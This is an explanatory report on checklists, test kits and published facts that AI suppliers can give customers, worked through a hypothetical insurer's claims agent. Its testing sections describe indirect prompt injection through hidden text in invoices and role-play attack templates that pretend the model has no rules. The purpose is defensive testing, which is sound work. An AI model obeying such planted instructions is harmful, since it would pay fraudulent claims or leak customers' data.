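# Checklists, test kits and other aids AI suppliers can give customers to judge safety and reliability for a task

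## Who supplies AI, who uses it, and what could be handed over

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. They license a model, or buy a product that another company has built on one, and then have to decide whether it is good enough for a job that they know well but the seller may barely know. A model here means a trained program, usually a large language model, that takes in text or images and produces an answer. An agent is a system built around a model that also takes actions, such as opening a customer's file or sending a payment, with little supervision. As well as giving misleading answers, an agent can send a wrong payment before anyone notices the mistake.

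The supplier, meaning the company that sells or licenses the AI, can help its customer judge whether the AI is fit for a task. It might provide a list of questions to work through, software for running tests, or a written account of the results of its own tests. "Assurance aid" is a general name for anything a supplier gives a customer for this purpose. Researchers, regulators and AI companies disagree about which aids are worth having and who should do the judging.

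### The parties

A model developer trains the model. An integrator builds a product on another company's model, so it is both a customer of the developer and a supplier to everyone who buys the product. The customer is the organisation that uses the AI for its own task. The end user is the person who deals with the finished system, such as a clerk in the customer's office or a member of the public reporting a leaking roof.

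One company can hold several of these roles. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, gives the example of a scheduling assistant. OpenAI trained the underlying model, GPT-4, so it was the model developer. It also served the model and connected it to tools. A separate app company wrote the instructions, the user interface and a template for the invitation emails. Shavit and colleagues count both companies as "system deployers", their name for whoever builds and operates the system on top of a model. If the app company had also fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on its own data, it would have taken on part of the developer's role.

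In law, "deployer" usually means the customer. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "provider" puts a system on the market under its own name and a "deployer" uses it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which compares British and EU documents on AI in public services, notes that one organisation can have both sets of duties. Lawmakers have not made either party solely responsible. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 43 provisions that apply to deployers and 40 that apply to providers, though the count doesn't measure how demanding each duty is.

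### An insurer with 20,000 small claims

A hypothetical insurer receives about 20,000 small home-insurance claims a year, for damage such as burst pipes and cracked windows. It wants an AI agent to settle them by reading the claim and photographs, checking the policy, working out an amount, and then paying or refusing. An integrator offers one built on a large developer's model. The insurer has years of settled claims on file and experienced claims handlers, but nobody on its staff has tested an AI system.

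Some of the agent's errors would be harmless. In other cases, the agent would refuse valid claims, and a household that receives a confident refusal may never think to challenge it. Overpayments cost the insurer money and tend to raise other policyholders' premiums later.

Real insurers are already close to this. In July 2025 Allianz launched a system in Australia for claims under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents working on each claim. One checks the policy, another confirms that there was a storm, others look for fraud and calculate the payment, and the last writes a summary for a human, who decides on the payment. All of this takes less than five minutes. Allianz goes further in German pet insurance, where fully automated processing covered 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to its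 *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

Even small insurance claims can be complicated. iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* reports an example from Kranthi Nekkalapu, an executive at the Australian insurer Suncorp. A storm brings a tree down on a retaining wall, the wall damages a pipe, and water from the pipe ruins the carpets in a garage. Cover depends on whether the cause was the storm, the leak or the impact of the tree, and experienced handlers spend a lot of time on such questions. Nekkalapu put the accuracy of Suncorp's agents at 99 percent, but iTnews did not report the test behind that figure. At 20,000 claims a year, 99 percent accuracy would mean 200 wrong decisions, and the figure alone does not show how many of them would be refusals. Suncorp expects to require human review of rejected claims.

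### Testing a model and testing a system

A developer tests its model before release, but the insurer would switch on a larger system. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides a typical application into an input filter, a system prompt, an external knowledge base, the model and an output filter. For the insurer, the input filter might strip bank details out of a claimant's email. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every case, might set a payment limit. The knowledge base would hold the policy wordings, and the output filter would check that a payment instruction is valid before it goes through. The insurer's system would also include the tools that the agent operates and the claims handlers who review its refusals, making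 the model one of seven parts.

IMDA recommends both output testing and component testing. In output testing, the tester gives the application realistic claims and checks its outputs without examining how it produced them. In component testing, the tester runs one part on its own, or switches a part off and sees what changes. Component testing is worth doing even when the outputs look fine, because an application can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents. For example, an agent might correctly approve a burst-pipe claim based on someone else's motor policy, and an accuracy score would not reveal the error.

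Two results from 2026 suggest how much the software around a model can affect its score. Both come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of small puzzle games. A model plays them through a harness, software that presents each situation, carries out the model's moves and keeps its notes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. With OpenAI's harness it scored 99.9%, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits that gain to two changes around the model: it kept its earlier reasoning from step to step, and the software condensed long sessions.

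OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher scores, and puzzle games are very different from insurance work. But a buyer doesn't need to decide which score is fair. Each score measures a model and a harness together, so an integrator that leaves the two settings off may sell a much weaker product under the same model's name. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also wrote in a January 2026 engineering article that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The article distinguishes what an agent reports from what has happened. A travel agent program may say it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, the insurer would test whether the right sum reached the right account.

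Safety raises the same issue. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety, which concerns a general model whatever its use, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a particular setting. Upstream questions include whether the model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb, while a downstream question might be whether a self-driving car is safe on certain roads in certain weather. Developers of frontier models mostly work on upstream safety, but the insurer is worried almost entirely about downstream safety.

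Writers on AI safety disagree about how far a developer can settle safety questions on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that with few exceptions nobody can answer such questions by looking at a model alone. One of their examples is the phishing email, which reads like any other email and does its damage through a link that the model never sees. Their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they made the claim less strongly for accidents. Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket rules either way do not help. O'Keefe's position fits the insurer better, because a developer's figures on how often its model invents facts are useful but don't show whether the finished agent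 turns away valid claims. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) similarly warns that people often mistake a model's pass on a fairness test for fairness in the whole system, including its staff and procedures.

### Reliable is not the same as safe

Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly across repeated runs and ordinary variation in conditions. A reliable agent reaches the same correct decision if the insurer submits the same claim five times, or if one claimant writes "the pipe burst" and another writes "the pipe gave way". Safety concerns the harm that results from using the system, and a system can have either property without the other.

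Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in safety-critical systems for about 40 years, argued in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM that a reliable product can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. A reliable gun harms nobody when fired in an empty desert, but firing it in a crowded mall is unsafe even though the gun is just as reliable. Leveson's other example is relevant to anyone buying a component with a good record. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but it led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. In the hundreds of software-related accidents Leveson had examined, the software had generally done what people asked of it, and the problem was in what they had asked for.

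Leveson was writing about machines that can injure people, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that settles claims, which only moves money. Suppose the integrator's instructions tell the agent to refuse any claim filed more than 30 days after the damage, but the policy gives householders who were in hospital more time. The agent applies the 30-day rule every time, however the claimant words the letter. Tests that compare its decisions with its instructions show no errors, but some people don't receive money the insurer owes them.

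Researchers who measure agents sometimes define "safety" more narrowly. For Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, it means that failures stay within bounds when they happen. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the rest. They also found that across 15 models and 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal but reliability rose only slightly.

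### Five kinds of aid

What a supplier could hand over comes in five main forms:

- A checklist is a fixed list of questions or steps to complete before or during use, each with the evidence that would satisfy it.
- A test kit contains software, example cases and scoring rules with which the customer runs its own tests.
- A fact document, such as a model card (or a system card, for a whole system), states intended uses, test results and known limits.
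- A safety argument, which engineers call a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.
- A certificate is a statement from an outside body that a product, or the company behind it, has met a named standard.

Governments and foundations already issue some of these aids. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI uses procurement check sheets, with one verification step before release and another after a major model update. Singapore has a process checklist called the AI Verify Testing Framework and an open-source test kit called Project Moonshot. Neither kind of aid defines what level of performance is good enough. Singapore's IMDA tells each organisation to set its own baseline, and says it won't offer a universal one because a medical diagnosis tool and a general enquiry desk need different levels of accuracy.

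### OpenAI's 2023 paper

An OpenAI white paper of December 2023 is an early statement of the whole problem. In its example, a user wants ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and an AI assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the credit card, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can therefore blame someone else. Shavit and colleagues propose baseline practices for each party, with at least one person or company accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

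The first practice Shavit and colleagues describe is to check that the agent suits the task, which they assign to "either the system deployer or the user". Agents are hard to test because they act in long sequences, so rare errors add up. If each of ten steps goes right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, all ten go right only about 90 times in 100. Shavit and colleagues suggest testing each subtask separately. One early builder of a troubleshooting agent split the work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and wrote a set of tests for each. Where a full breakdown is too difficult, they suggest starting with high-risk actions such as financial transactions, which for the insurer means the payment step. Good results on the parts do not prove that the agent will combine them properly, so the tester must also run the whole task in conditions as close as possible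 to real use. Even that will miss some rare and strange cases, so they suggest human approval for high-stakes actions. But they worry that a person who has to approve many decisions quickly may stop looking at them. The insurer's 20,000 claims come to about 80 each working day.

The paper gives a technical reason for leaving this work to the parties downstream. The science of predicting a model's behaviour from its training was in its infancy, so a developer could not guarantee to deployers and users how its model would behave. There were small exceptions, such as that a model cannot recite a text its developer kept out of the training data entirely. The reason is fair, though it came from a developer with something to gain from it. But a company that cannot guarantee a result can still measure it and share the measurements, and Shavit and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They listed as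 an open question which evaluations people should expect from the developer, and suggested universally useful checks, such as whether a system tends to pursue its user's goals. They also left open what counts as "sufficient" evaluation. The wording "the system deployer or the user" would let the integrator and the insurer each assume that the other had done the testing.

The paper's description of the technology is out of date. It describes GPT-4 as able to complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. By July 2026, an OpenAI model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and insurers had AI agents working on live claims.

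There are at least five views on who should evaluate what. Some people want customers to do the testing, using checklists and test kits from the supplier. Others want suppliers to publish standard facts and let buyers judge for themselves. A third group wants suppliers to hand over a safety argument, along with the conditions of use under which it holds. A fourth wants independent testers between supplier and customer, and a fifth wants the supplier to keep the burden of proof. They disagree about whether a supplier's results hold for the customer's task and for the next version of the model, how much testing one task needs, whether customers can do that testing, and who is answerable when an evaluation misses a failure.

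## The view that customers should test, with checklists and test kits from the supplier

Some people want the supplier to provide software, example cases and instructions, and the customer to do the testing, because only the customer can tell whether a result is good enough. An insurer, for example, knows things about its claims that no AI supplier does. It has records of years of decisions, and its claims handlers can tell an ordinary burst pipe from a suspicious one. Its managers know how wrongful refusals and overpayments affect households and the company's accounts.

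The consequences of errors vary so much between customers that no single set of tests could suit them all. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) compares a maker of aerospace parts with a company that runs a virtual companion. The manufacturer may not worry about hateful language from its AI, but an invented technical figure could make a part unsafe. The companion company can tolerate an occasional invented fact but not hateful language.

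Customers' own tests are also harder to game. A model can do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the questions. The insurer's settled claims are private, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

Some of the clearest support for customer testing comes from suppliers. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) tells business leaders that the company's own tests cannot capture everything that matters in one firm's workflow, and that they should learn to write tests for their own work. ("Eval" is short for "evaluation".) OpenAI's own staff use dozens of such tests for particular products and internal tasks. The advice suits OpenAI because it leaves a lot of work to the customer, but it is also an admission that the scores in a launch announcement aren't enough to decide whether to buy. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and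 build evaluations* similarly advises that test cases should mirror the customer's real mix of work, including unusual cases.

In Singapore, two government bodies have turned the idea into working tools: IMDA and GovTech, the government's technology agency, where Goh and colleagues work. According to IMDA, Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft are premier members of the AI Verify Foundation, which develops Singapore's open-source test kit. Their support for the kit doesn't show who they think should do the testing.

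### A test kit, step by step

OpenAI's documentation includes a very small test in which a model sorts IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" and "Other". A person also labels each ticket, and a program counts how often the labels match. The insurer's test would have the same parts, but each would take more work.

The customer first has to write down what the agent should do and what it must never do. Anthropic gives "safe outputs" as an example of a bad criterion and "a content filter flags fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs as toxic" as a good one. A tester can count the flagged outputs, although the count will leave out any toxic outputs that the filter misses. The insurer could likewise replace "settle claims accurately", which is too vague to test, with "refuse no more than five of 1,000 valid claims". It could also test a ban on paying any account that the policyholder hasn't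 named. Anthropic also suggests grading errors by severity, for example by requiring that 90% of them cause only inconvenience. The customer then has to define "inconvenience", and people may disagree about whether it covers a payment that arrives late after a flood.

The customer then lists what could go wrong. IMDA suggests starting with the ways people will use the application, checking which common risks apply to each, and asking whether the harm would matter. Harm is more likely when an application acts without human review, produces more output than people can check, or accepts free text. The claims agent would do all three, at least when it pays claims.

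The insurer then needs test cases. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends a mix of typical cases, edge cases (rare or awkward ones) and adversarial cases, in which someone is trying to make the system misbehave. Old claims can supply the typical cases, but the old decisions are not always right. If handlers wrongly refused some claims and nobody complained, the agent will score higher for repeating the mistake when the test measures agreement with the old decisions. Experienced handlers should therefore decide the test claims afresh, without seeing the original outcome.

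Suncorp's storm, fallen tree and broken pipe would make a good edge case. A hostile case could be a claimant's repair invoice with hidden text telling the agent to approve the claim. Security specialists call this an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives inside a document. Goh and colleagues advise testing a single risk in each case, so that it is clear what a failure means, and writing cases the way local people write. GovTech's own cases include Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. As a rule of thumb, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 cases for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one, though these numbers are little help with rare errors.

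Once the cases are ready, the tester runs them through the whole application, which is called output testing, closed-box testing or black-box testing. GovTech's team recommends a single connection to the entire application, through which software can submit cases automatically. The insurer needs the integrator to provide this connection, along with a dummy payment system so that no test sends real money. For agents, OpenAI also recommends checking whether the agent chose the right tool and gave it the right details, such as a policy number. This check requires access to the agent's logs.

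A payment is easy to grade because a program can compare it with the correct amount to the cent. A letter explaining a refusal is harder, and IMDA suggests splitting the text into single statements and checking each one. Suppose a letter makes five statements about the claimant's cover, of which four are correct, while a full explanation would need eight. Its precision is 4/5, or 80%, and its completeness is 4/8, or 50%. The insurer might care more about completeness if one of the missing statements is that the claimant can appeal.

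Customers often use another AI model to grade this kind of text, because people are slow and expensive. According to OpenAI, strong models agree with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another. But model graders tend to favour longer answers, and the order of the answers can affect their grades. A grader that disagrees with the handlers on one case in five could miss many wrongful refusals, so the handlers should mark a sample themselves and compare their marks with the model's.

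Suppliers and regulators differ on how much of the grading to automate. Anthropic tells customers to prefer many automatically graded cases to a few that people grade carefully, while IMDA warns against relying on AI graders alone when the stakes are high. The insurer can use both methods, with software checking thousands of payment amounts and handlers reading the refusals.

People should also read the failures. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the traveller a better result. An insurer may not want an agent to use loopholes in its policy wordings, but it would want to know if the agent did.

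IMDA recommends choosing the pass mark before seeing results, so that nobody can move it to fit the score. Customers may adjust it later if they record their reasons. Where the law sets no figure, IMDA suggests comparing the application with human performance, similar products or its own previous version. The insurer could ask its handlers to decide the same test claims and require the agent to do at least as well as they do. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", which means even a rare failure is unacceptable, whatever the average score.

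A test result applies only to the version the customer tested. IMDA recommends repeating the tests after any significant change, such as a new model or new instructions, and running a smaller set on a regular schedule. User complaints are a good source of new test cases.

### What the suppliers' tools leave to the customer

Software is most useful in the middle of this procedure, where it can submit cases, apply a grader, store the results and repeat the tests next month. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes this process in Project Moonshot, Singapore's open-source kit. The user connects an application, selects a test for data disclosure, sets up an AI grader, chooses the number of prompts and receives a rating from A to E. An A would reassure the insurer about data disclosure, but it wouldn't show whether the agent understands burst pipes.

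The customer still has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable, what the right answers are and how well the system must perform. In OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, a worked example about processing receipts, experts grade and correct the system's outputs, and the team then works out what each kind of failure costs. OpenAI can remind customers to ask about cost, but only the customer can estimate it, such as what a wrongful refusal would cost an insurer.

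Customers can't count on the tools to last, either. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, a hosted service in which customers could define tests and store results. Evals became read-only on 31 October, and OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 30 November. OpenAI recommends replacing it with Promptfoo, an open-source program. OpenAI (2026) explains how to rebuild each test there by hand, and warns that customers must validate rebuilt graders before relying on them and that some scores may differ.

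The company behind Promptfoo had already announced that it was joining OpenAI. Its team has promised to keep the program open source and continue supporting other suppliers' models. Even so, a buyer comparing OpenAI's model with a competitor's may prefer test software that neither company controls.

Suppliers also retire the AI models used as graders. OpenAI's guide recommends its o3 model for grading, and o3 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. The Moonshot walkthrough uses GPT-4o, two versions of which shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy is to give customers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, so that they can test the replacement, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But its schedule shows only three months between notice and shutdown for those versions of GPT-4o. An insurer would be wise to keep its test claims, correct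 answers and pass marks in ordinary files that any program can read.

### GovTech's pilot

Goh and colleagues describe a framework in which an organisation chooses the risks that matter to it and then tests for them. To choose, it starts from published lists of AI risks, keeps those that could arise in its own work, and consults its legal, product, technical and compliance staff. It should divide a risk into smaller ones only if they need different remedies. GovTech tried the whole procedure on two chatbots that were about to go into public use.

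GovTech settled on three categories:

- Undesirable content covers hateful, insulting, sexual and violent text, self-harm, and other misconduct.
- Specialised advice covers law, finance and medicine. People may trust a government chatbot and act on advice that it isn't qualified to give.
- Political content covers domestic politics, geopolitics, and policies on race and religion. A chatbot that takes sides could damage trust in an apolitical public service.

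Some subcategories have two levels of severity. Hateful text, for instance, ranges from negative stereotypes to calls for violence. Teams can leave out tests that don't suit their product, so a team building a chatbot that teaches biology would skip the medical ones.

The testers wrote or collected 1,600 basic prompts, then used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. An attack template disguises a request, for example as a role-play in which the model supposedly has no rules. Goh and colleagues define the safety score as the share of safe responses.

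Deciding what counted as safe was harder. Off-the-shelf filters can detect hate speech, but they can't detect everything a particular organisation wants its chatbot to avoid. A shop might want its refund chatbot to stay off the subject of self-harm, even if the chatbot would answer kindly and sensibly. Goh and colleagues suggest using refusals as a stand-in for safety in such cases. A program can look for phrases such as "I cannot", a small specialised model can classify the responses, or a general AI model can grade them. GovTech's two chatbots responded very differently, but an AI grader picked up the nuances best, and the same grader could handle both chatbots.

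A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on this measure, so Goh and colleagues tell organisations to test usefulness separately. The problem is worse for a claims agent, because a cautious answer may itself cause harm.

Like IMDA, Goh and colleagues set no universal pass mark, because acceptable risk varies between uses. They suggest treating the first results as a baseline to improve on, and reading the failures to judge whether they are tolerable. Some risk would remain even with a perfect score, since models vary from run to run and graders make mistakes. An application with a poor score can sometimes still be released, because a login requirement, for example, could make attacks less likely.

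GovTech has since built Litmus, a testing service for government agencies. By default, an application passes if at least 95% of its responses are safe, though agencies can change this threshold. An application tested on 1,600 prompts could therefore give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. IMDA defends the 95% figure by arguing that most users are benign and no application can resist every clever attack. It adds that even one failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation regardless of the overall score.

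According to Goh and colleagues, the pilot exposed risks in time for the developers to act and made stakeholders more confident. They did not publish the chatbots' scores or how often the grader agreed with people. The pilot is good evidence that a skilled government team can run the procedure, but weak evidence that a passing score predicts safe use. Goh and colleagues wanted such tests to add to the model developers' own, and worried that the tests might shift the burden away from those developers.

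### Singapore's starter kit

IMDA published version 1.0 of its starter kit in January 2026, drawing on a testing pilot with more than 30 companies and comments from more than 60. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* describes an earlier version, which covered four risks. Version 1.0 added a fifth, bias in decision making, which matters a lot to anyone who settles claims.

| Risk | How the kit tests outputs | What it might mean for the insurer |
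|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Compare answers with correct ones or with source documents, and ask questions outside the application's subject | The agent cites an exclusion that is not in the policy |
| Bias in decision making | Compare results across groups, or change one personal detail and run the case again | The same leak earns a smaller payment under a different surname |
| Undesirable content | Try to draw out harmful or unlawful text, and check that the application still helps with ordinary requests | The agent insults an angry claimant |
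| Data leakage | Try to extract private information, again checking for excessive caution | The agent reveals a neighbour's claim |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Attack through the user's message or through a document | An invoice with hidden text triggers a payment |

The kit also lists benchmarks for common situations, such as questions about Singapore's law, though several were still in development when the kit came out. IMDA recommends none for bias or data leakage, because what counts as fair or private depends on the application. An insurer would therefore have to write its own tests for those two of the five risks, and probably for accuracy too, since no public benchmark covers its policy wordings.

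One of the kit's case studies resembles the insurer's problem. CREX, a startup, uses hotels' invoices and electricity bills to estimate their carbon emissions. Its staff didn't know where to begin with AI risks. With guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte, they gave priority to the risk of inaccurate figures, then to manipulation, such as a document containing a prompt to report zero emissions. Much of the value came from deciding what to test first, and CREX had expert help with that.

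The starter kit applies to text applications that answer questions, summarise or draft. IMDA leaves agents and systems that handle images to future versions, so the kit does not yet cover the claims agent, which looks at photographs and sends money. IMDA has a separate framework for agents, but it is about managing risks and keeping people accountable. IMDA updated that framework with case studies in May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. The starter kit is also mainly for people who build or test applications. The insurer could test outputs by itself, but it would need the integrator's help to test the separate components.

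### Two existing checklists

Checklists can cover things that a test kit can't, such as who responds when the agent fails. The *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024), from the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, is for both the developers of medical AI and the hospitals that use it. It has checkpoints at the planning stage, before a small pilot, before full deployment, and at intervals afterwards. A hospital can use the pre-pilot checkpoint when buying, by requiring the developer to supply the evidence for it.

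The form has two main roles. A "Reporter" collects evidence for each yes-or-no question and notes where the documents are. A "Reviewer" then records separately whether the Reporter provided evidence and whether the system meets the criterion. Separating these judgments is sensible, because extensive documentation can easily be mistaken for proof that the system meets the criterion. The Reviewer may be an executive at the same organisation, although the Coalition would prefer an outside review as well.

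In a sample entry on the form, the question is whether the team will compare patients' outcomes across social groups. The Reporter writes that emergency admissions fell overall, but that Black patients had more admissions than the majority group at the same risk threshold. The Reviewer notes the poorer outcomes, asks how the team chose the threshold and marks the criterion "Partial". Without the form, someone might have reported only the overall fall. But a team could answer "yes" however bad the results were, because the question is only whether it will make the comparison, and the form has no column for recording an answer that would stop deployment. The Coalition for Health AI also leaves the parties to decide which of them is responsible for what.

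The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* is shorter and needs no technical knowledge. It has 46 questions in nine groups, including an optional one on the environment, and buyers can pick the questions that matter most for their task. Each group also lists signs of a good answer and points to get in writing. Under testing, for example, a buyer should ask how the supplier tested the system "for this type of use" and look for "evidence of testing, not just assurances". Another question is whether the customer can test or review changes before they take effect.

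These are good questions for an insurer to ask an integrator, especially before signing anything. But twelve of the 46 are about data and only five are about testing and performance. The guide doesn't set a level of performance or explain how to check a confident but mistaken answer. A buyer could fill in every line using only what the supplier says.

Singapore's AI Verify process checklist has a similar limitation. For repeatability, it requires a company to run the same input several times, check that the outputs stay within limits the system's owner accepts, and document the check, so a company with generous limits would pass.

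### A specimen checklist for the insurer

The sample below emphasizes evidence, as the Coalition does, and uses plain wording like that of the Australian questions. It also has a column for answers that would stop deployment. The insurer would set its own figure for each limit before testing.

| | Question | Who can answer it | Evidence needed | Answer that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
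| 1 | Which claims may the agent settle, and what must it never do? | The insurer's head of claims | A signed list of claim types, a payment limit and unacceptable outcomes | Nobody has set a limit or agreed the list |
| 2 | Which versions of the model, instructions and tools did the tests cover? | The integrator | A version record that matches the product on offer | The insurer would run a different version |
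| 3 | How does the whole agent perform on this insurer's claims? | The insurer, with a test copy from the integrator | Results on past claims, including photographs and awkward cases | The only evidence is a demonstration or the model's benchmark scores |
| 4 | Are the "correct" answers in the test correct? | Two experienced claims handlers | Separate decisions by each handler, made without seeing the original outcome | The answers simply copy the archive |
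| 5 | How often does the agent refuse a valid claim? | The insurer | A count of wrongful refusals, kept apart from other errors | The rate is above the insurer's limit or worse than the handlers' own |
| 6 | Does the right sum reach the right account? | The insurer's finance staff and the integrator | Records from the dummy payment system, not the agent's own report | Any payment goes to the wrong account or exceeds the limit |
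| 7 | Do personal details change the decision when they should not? | The insurer's compliance staff | Pairs of claims that differ only in a name, an address or the quality of the English | The decision changes and nobody can justify it |
| 8 | Can a claimant trick the agent? | The integrator's security staff or an outside tester | Attempts using false photographs and instructions hidden in documents | Any attempt triggers a payment or reveals another customer's data |
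| 9 | Can the insurer trust the AI grader? | Claims handlers | Handlers' marks on a sample, including cases that the grader passed | The grader passes refusals that the handlers consider wrong |
| 10 | Can a household challenge a refusal? | The insurer's complaints team | Trial complaints that reach a person with power to change the decision | The complaint goes back to the agent |
| 11 | Can staff stop the agent and carry on without it? | The insurer's operations manager and the integrator | A timed drill, and a rota of handlers who can take over | Payments continue after the stop, or claims have nowhere to go |
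| 12 | Can the insurer re-test before a change takes effect? | The integrator, after checking with the model developer | A contract term on notice, and a saved set of tests | The supplier can change the agent without telling the insurer |

The insurer can work on rows 1 and 4 before speaking to any supplier, and the results will be useful whichever product it buys. It needs the integrator's cooperation for most of the other rows. If the integrator won't provide a test copy of the agent, the insurer can't fill in rows 3 and 5 to 9, which is reason enough not to buy.

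## The view that suppliers should publish standard facts and let buyers judge

Testing a claims agent properly would take weeks of the claims handlers' time, so the insurer can't do it for every product on the market. Some people therefore want every supplier to publish the same basic facts about its product, such as what it is for, how the supplier tested it and how often it failed. The insurer could read ten of these fact sheets in an afternoon, reject the clearly unsuitable products and test only the two or three that remain.

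This would also save the supplier work. An integrator with 500 customers could write one document for each version of its agent, rather than answer what might be 500 questionnaires with slightly different wording. It wouldn't need to know how much error each customer can tolerate, because each customer would apply its own pass mark to the same facts.

Customers too small to run tests at all would probably gain the most, since their alternative is often a sales demonstration.

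### FactSheets and model cards

In many industries, a supplier issues a declaration of conformity, its own statement that a product meets a named standard. In 2018, researchers at IBM proposed a version for AI services called a FactSheet. The supplier would answer set questions about a service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. AI services had no agreed standard to meet, so the supplier could only report the facts and let readers judge the service.

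Google researchers proposed the model card in 2019, with sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) explains that a FactSheet covers a whole AI system, while a model card covers only the model. The FactSheet template also includes a question about how the supplier will keep the system accurate after release, which the model-card template does not. Both differences would matter to the insurer, because it is buying a whole agent and expects to use it for years. But model cards became more popular after Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, adopted them.

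### What a useful entry contains

Buyers can rule out products this way only if the entries are precise. Here are two ways an integrator could describe the same imaginary claims agent:

| Field | Vague entry | Precise entry |
|---|---|---|
| Population tested | "Suitable for insurance claims" | Water and glass damage claims from three insurers, in English, 2024 to 2025 |
| Number of cases | "Extensively tested" | 2,000 claims, of which two experienced handlers judged 1,600 valid |
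| Error rate | "99% accurate" | Refused 24 of the 1,600 valid claims, or 1.5% (95% interval: 1.0% to 2.2%) |
| Version | "Powered by the latest models" | Agent 3.2, with the exact names of the model and the set of instructions |
| Known failures | "AI can make mistakes" | Often refuses claims in which one event causes another, such as a storm, a fallen tree and a broken pipe |

Both error rates could be true. If the 24 wrongful refusals were the agent's only mistakes, it decided 98.8% of the 2,000 claims correctly, which rounds to 99%. But an insurer that allows at most five wrongful refusals per 1,000 valid claims can use only the precise entry.

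The interval allows for luck in the choice of test claims and is roughly the range of true refusal rates that would fit the result. Even the bottom of this range is twice the insurer's limit, so the insurer has good reason to reject the agent without testing it. If 18,000 of the insurer's 20,000 claims a year are valid, a rate of 1.5% would mean 270 wrongful refusals a year. If the integrator had instead tested only 200 valid claims and found three wrongful refusals, the rate would still be 1.5%, but the interval would run from 0.3% to 4.3%, and the insurer couldn't tell whether the agent met its limit.

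A low error rate alone wouldn't justify buying the agent, because the three insurers in the test may have had simpler policies or easier claims. Published facts are more useful for rejecting products than for approving them.

### System cards and service cards

The documents AI developers publish today are mostly about models. According to OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office to US government agencies, suppliers' cards often summarise the training process, list risks and remedies, and give benchmark scores. Developers of the most advanced models also use their system cards to report tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

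The insurer could learn something useful from such a card. For example, if the developer reports that its model often obeys instructions hidden in documents, the insurer should worry about fake invoices. But the insurer couldn't complete the precise column of the table, because only the integrator could supply those facts about the finished agent.

A cloud provider's service card can be more specific to a particular task. In 2022, Amazon's cloud business began publishing "AI Service Cards" for individual services, including one that reads identity documents. Each card covers the service's intended uses and limits, and how to get good results from it. A card for a service that reads invoices could help the insurer judge one step of its process, but it would not show whether an agent that has read the invoice correctly will then apply the right clause of the policy.

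### The rule that gave American hospitals 31 facts

The United States has tried making suppliers provide standard facts. Many hospitals use software to make predictions, such as which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This software is often part of their electronic records system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies these systems. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that certified products support care at more than 96% of American hospitals.

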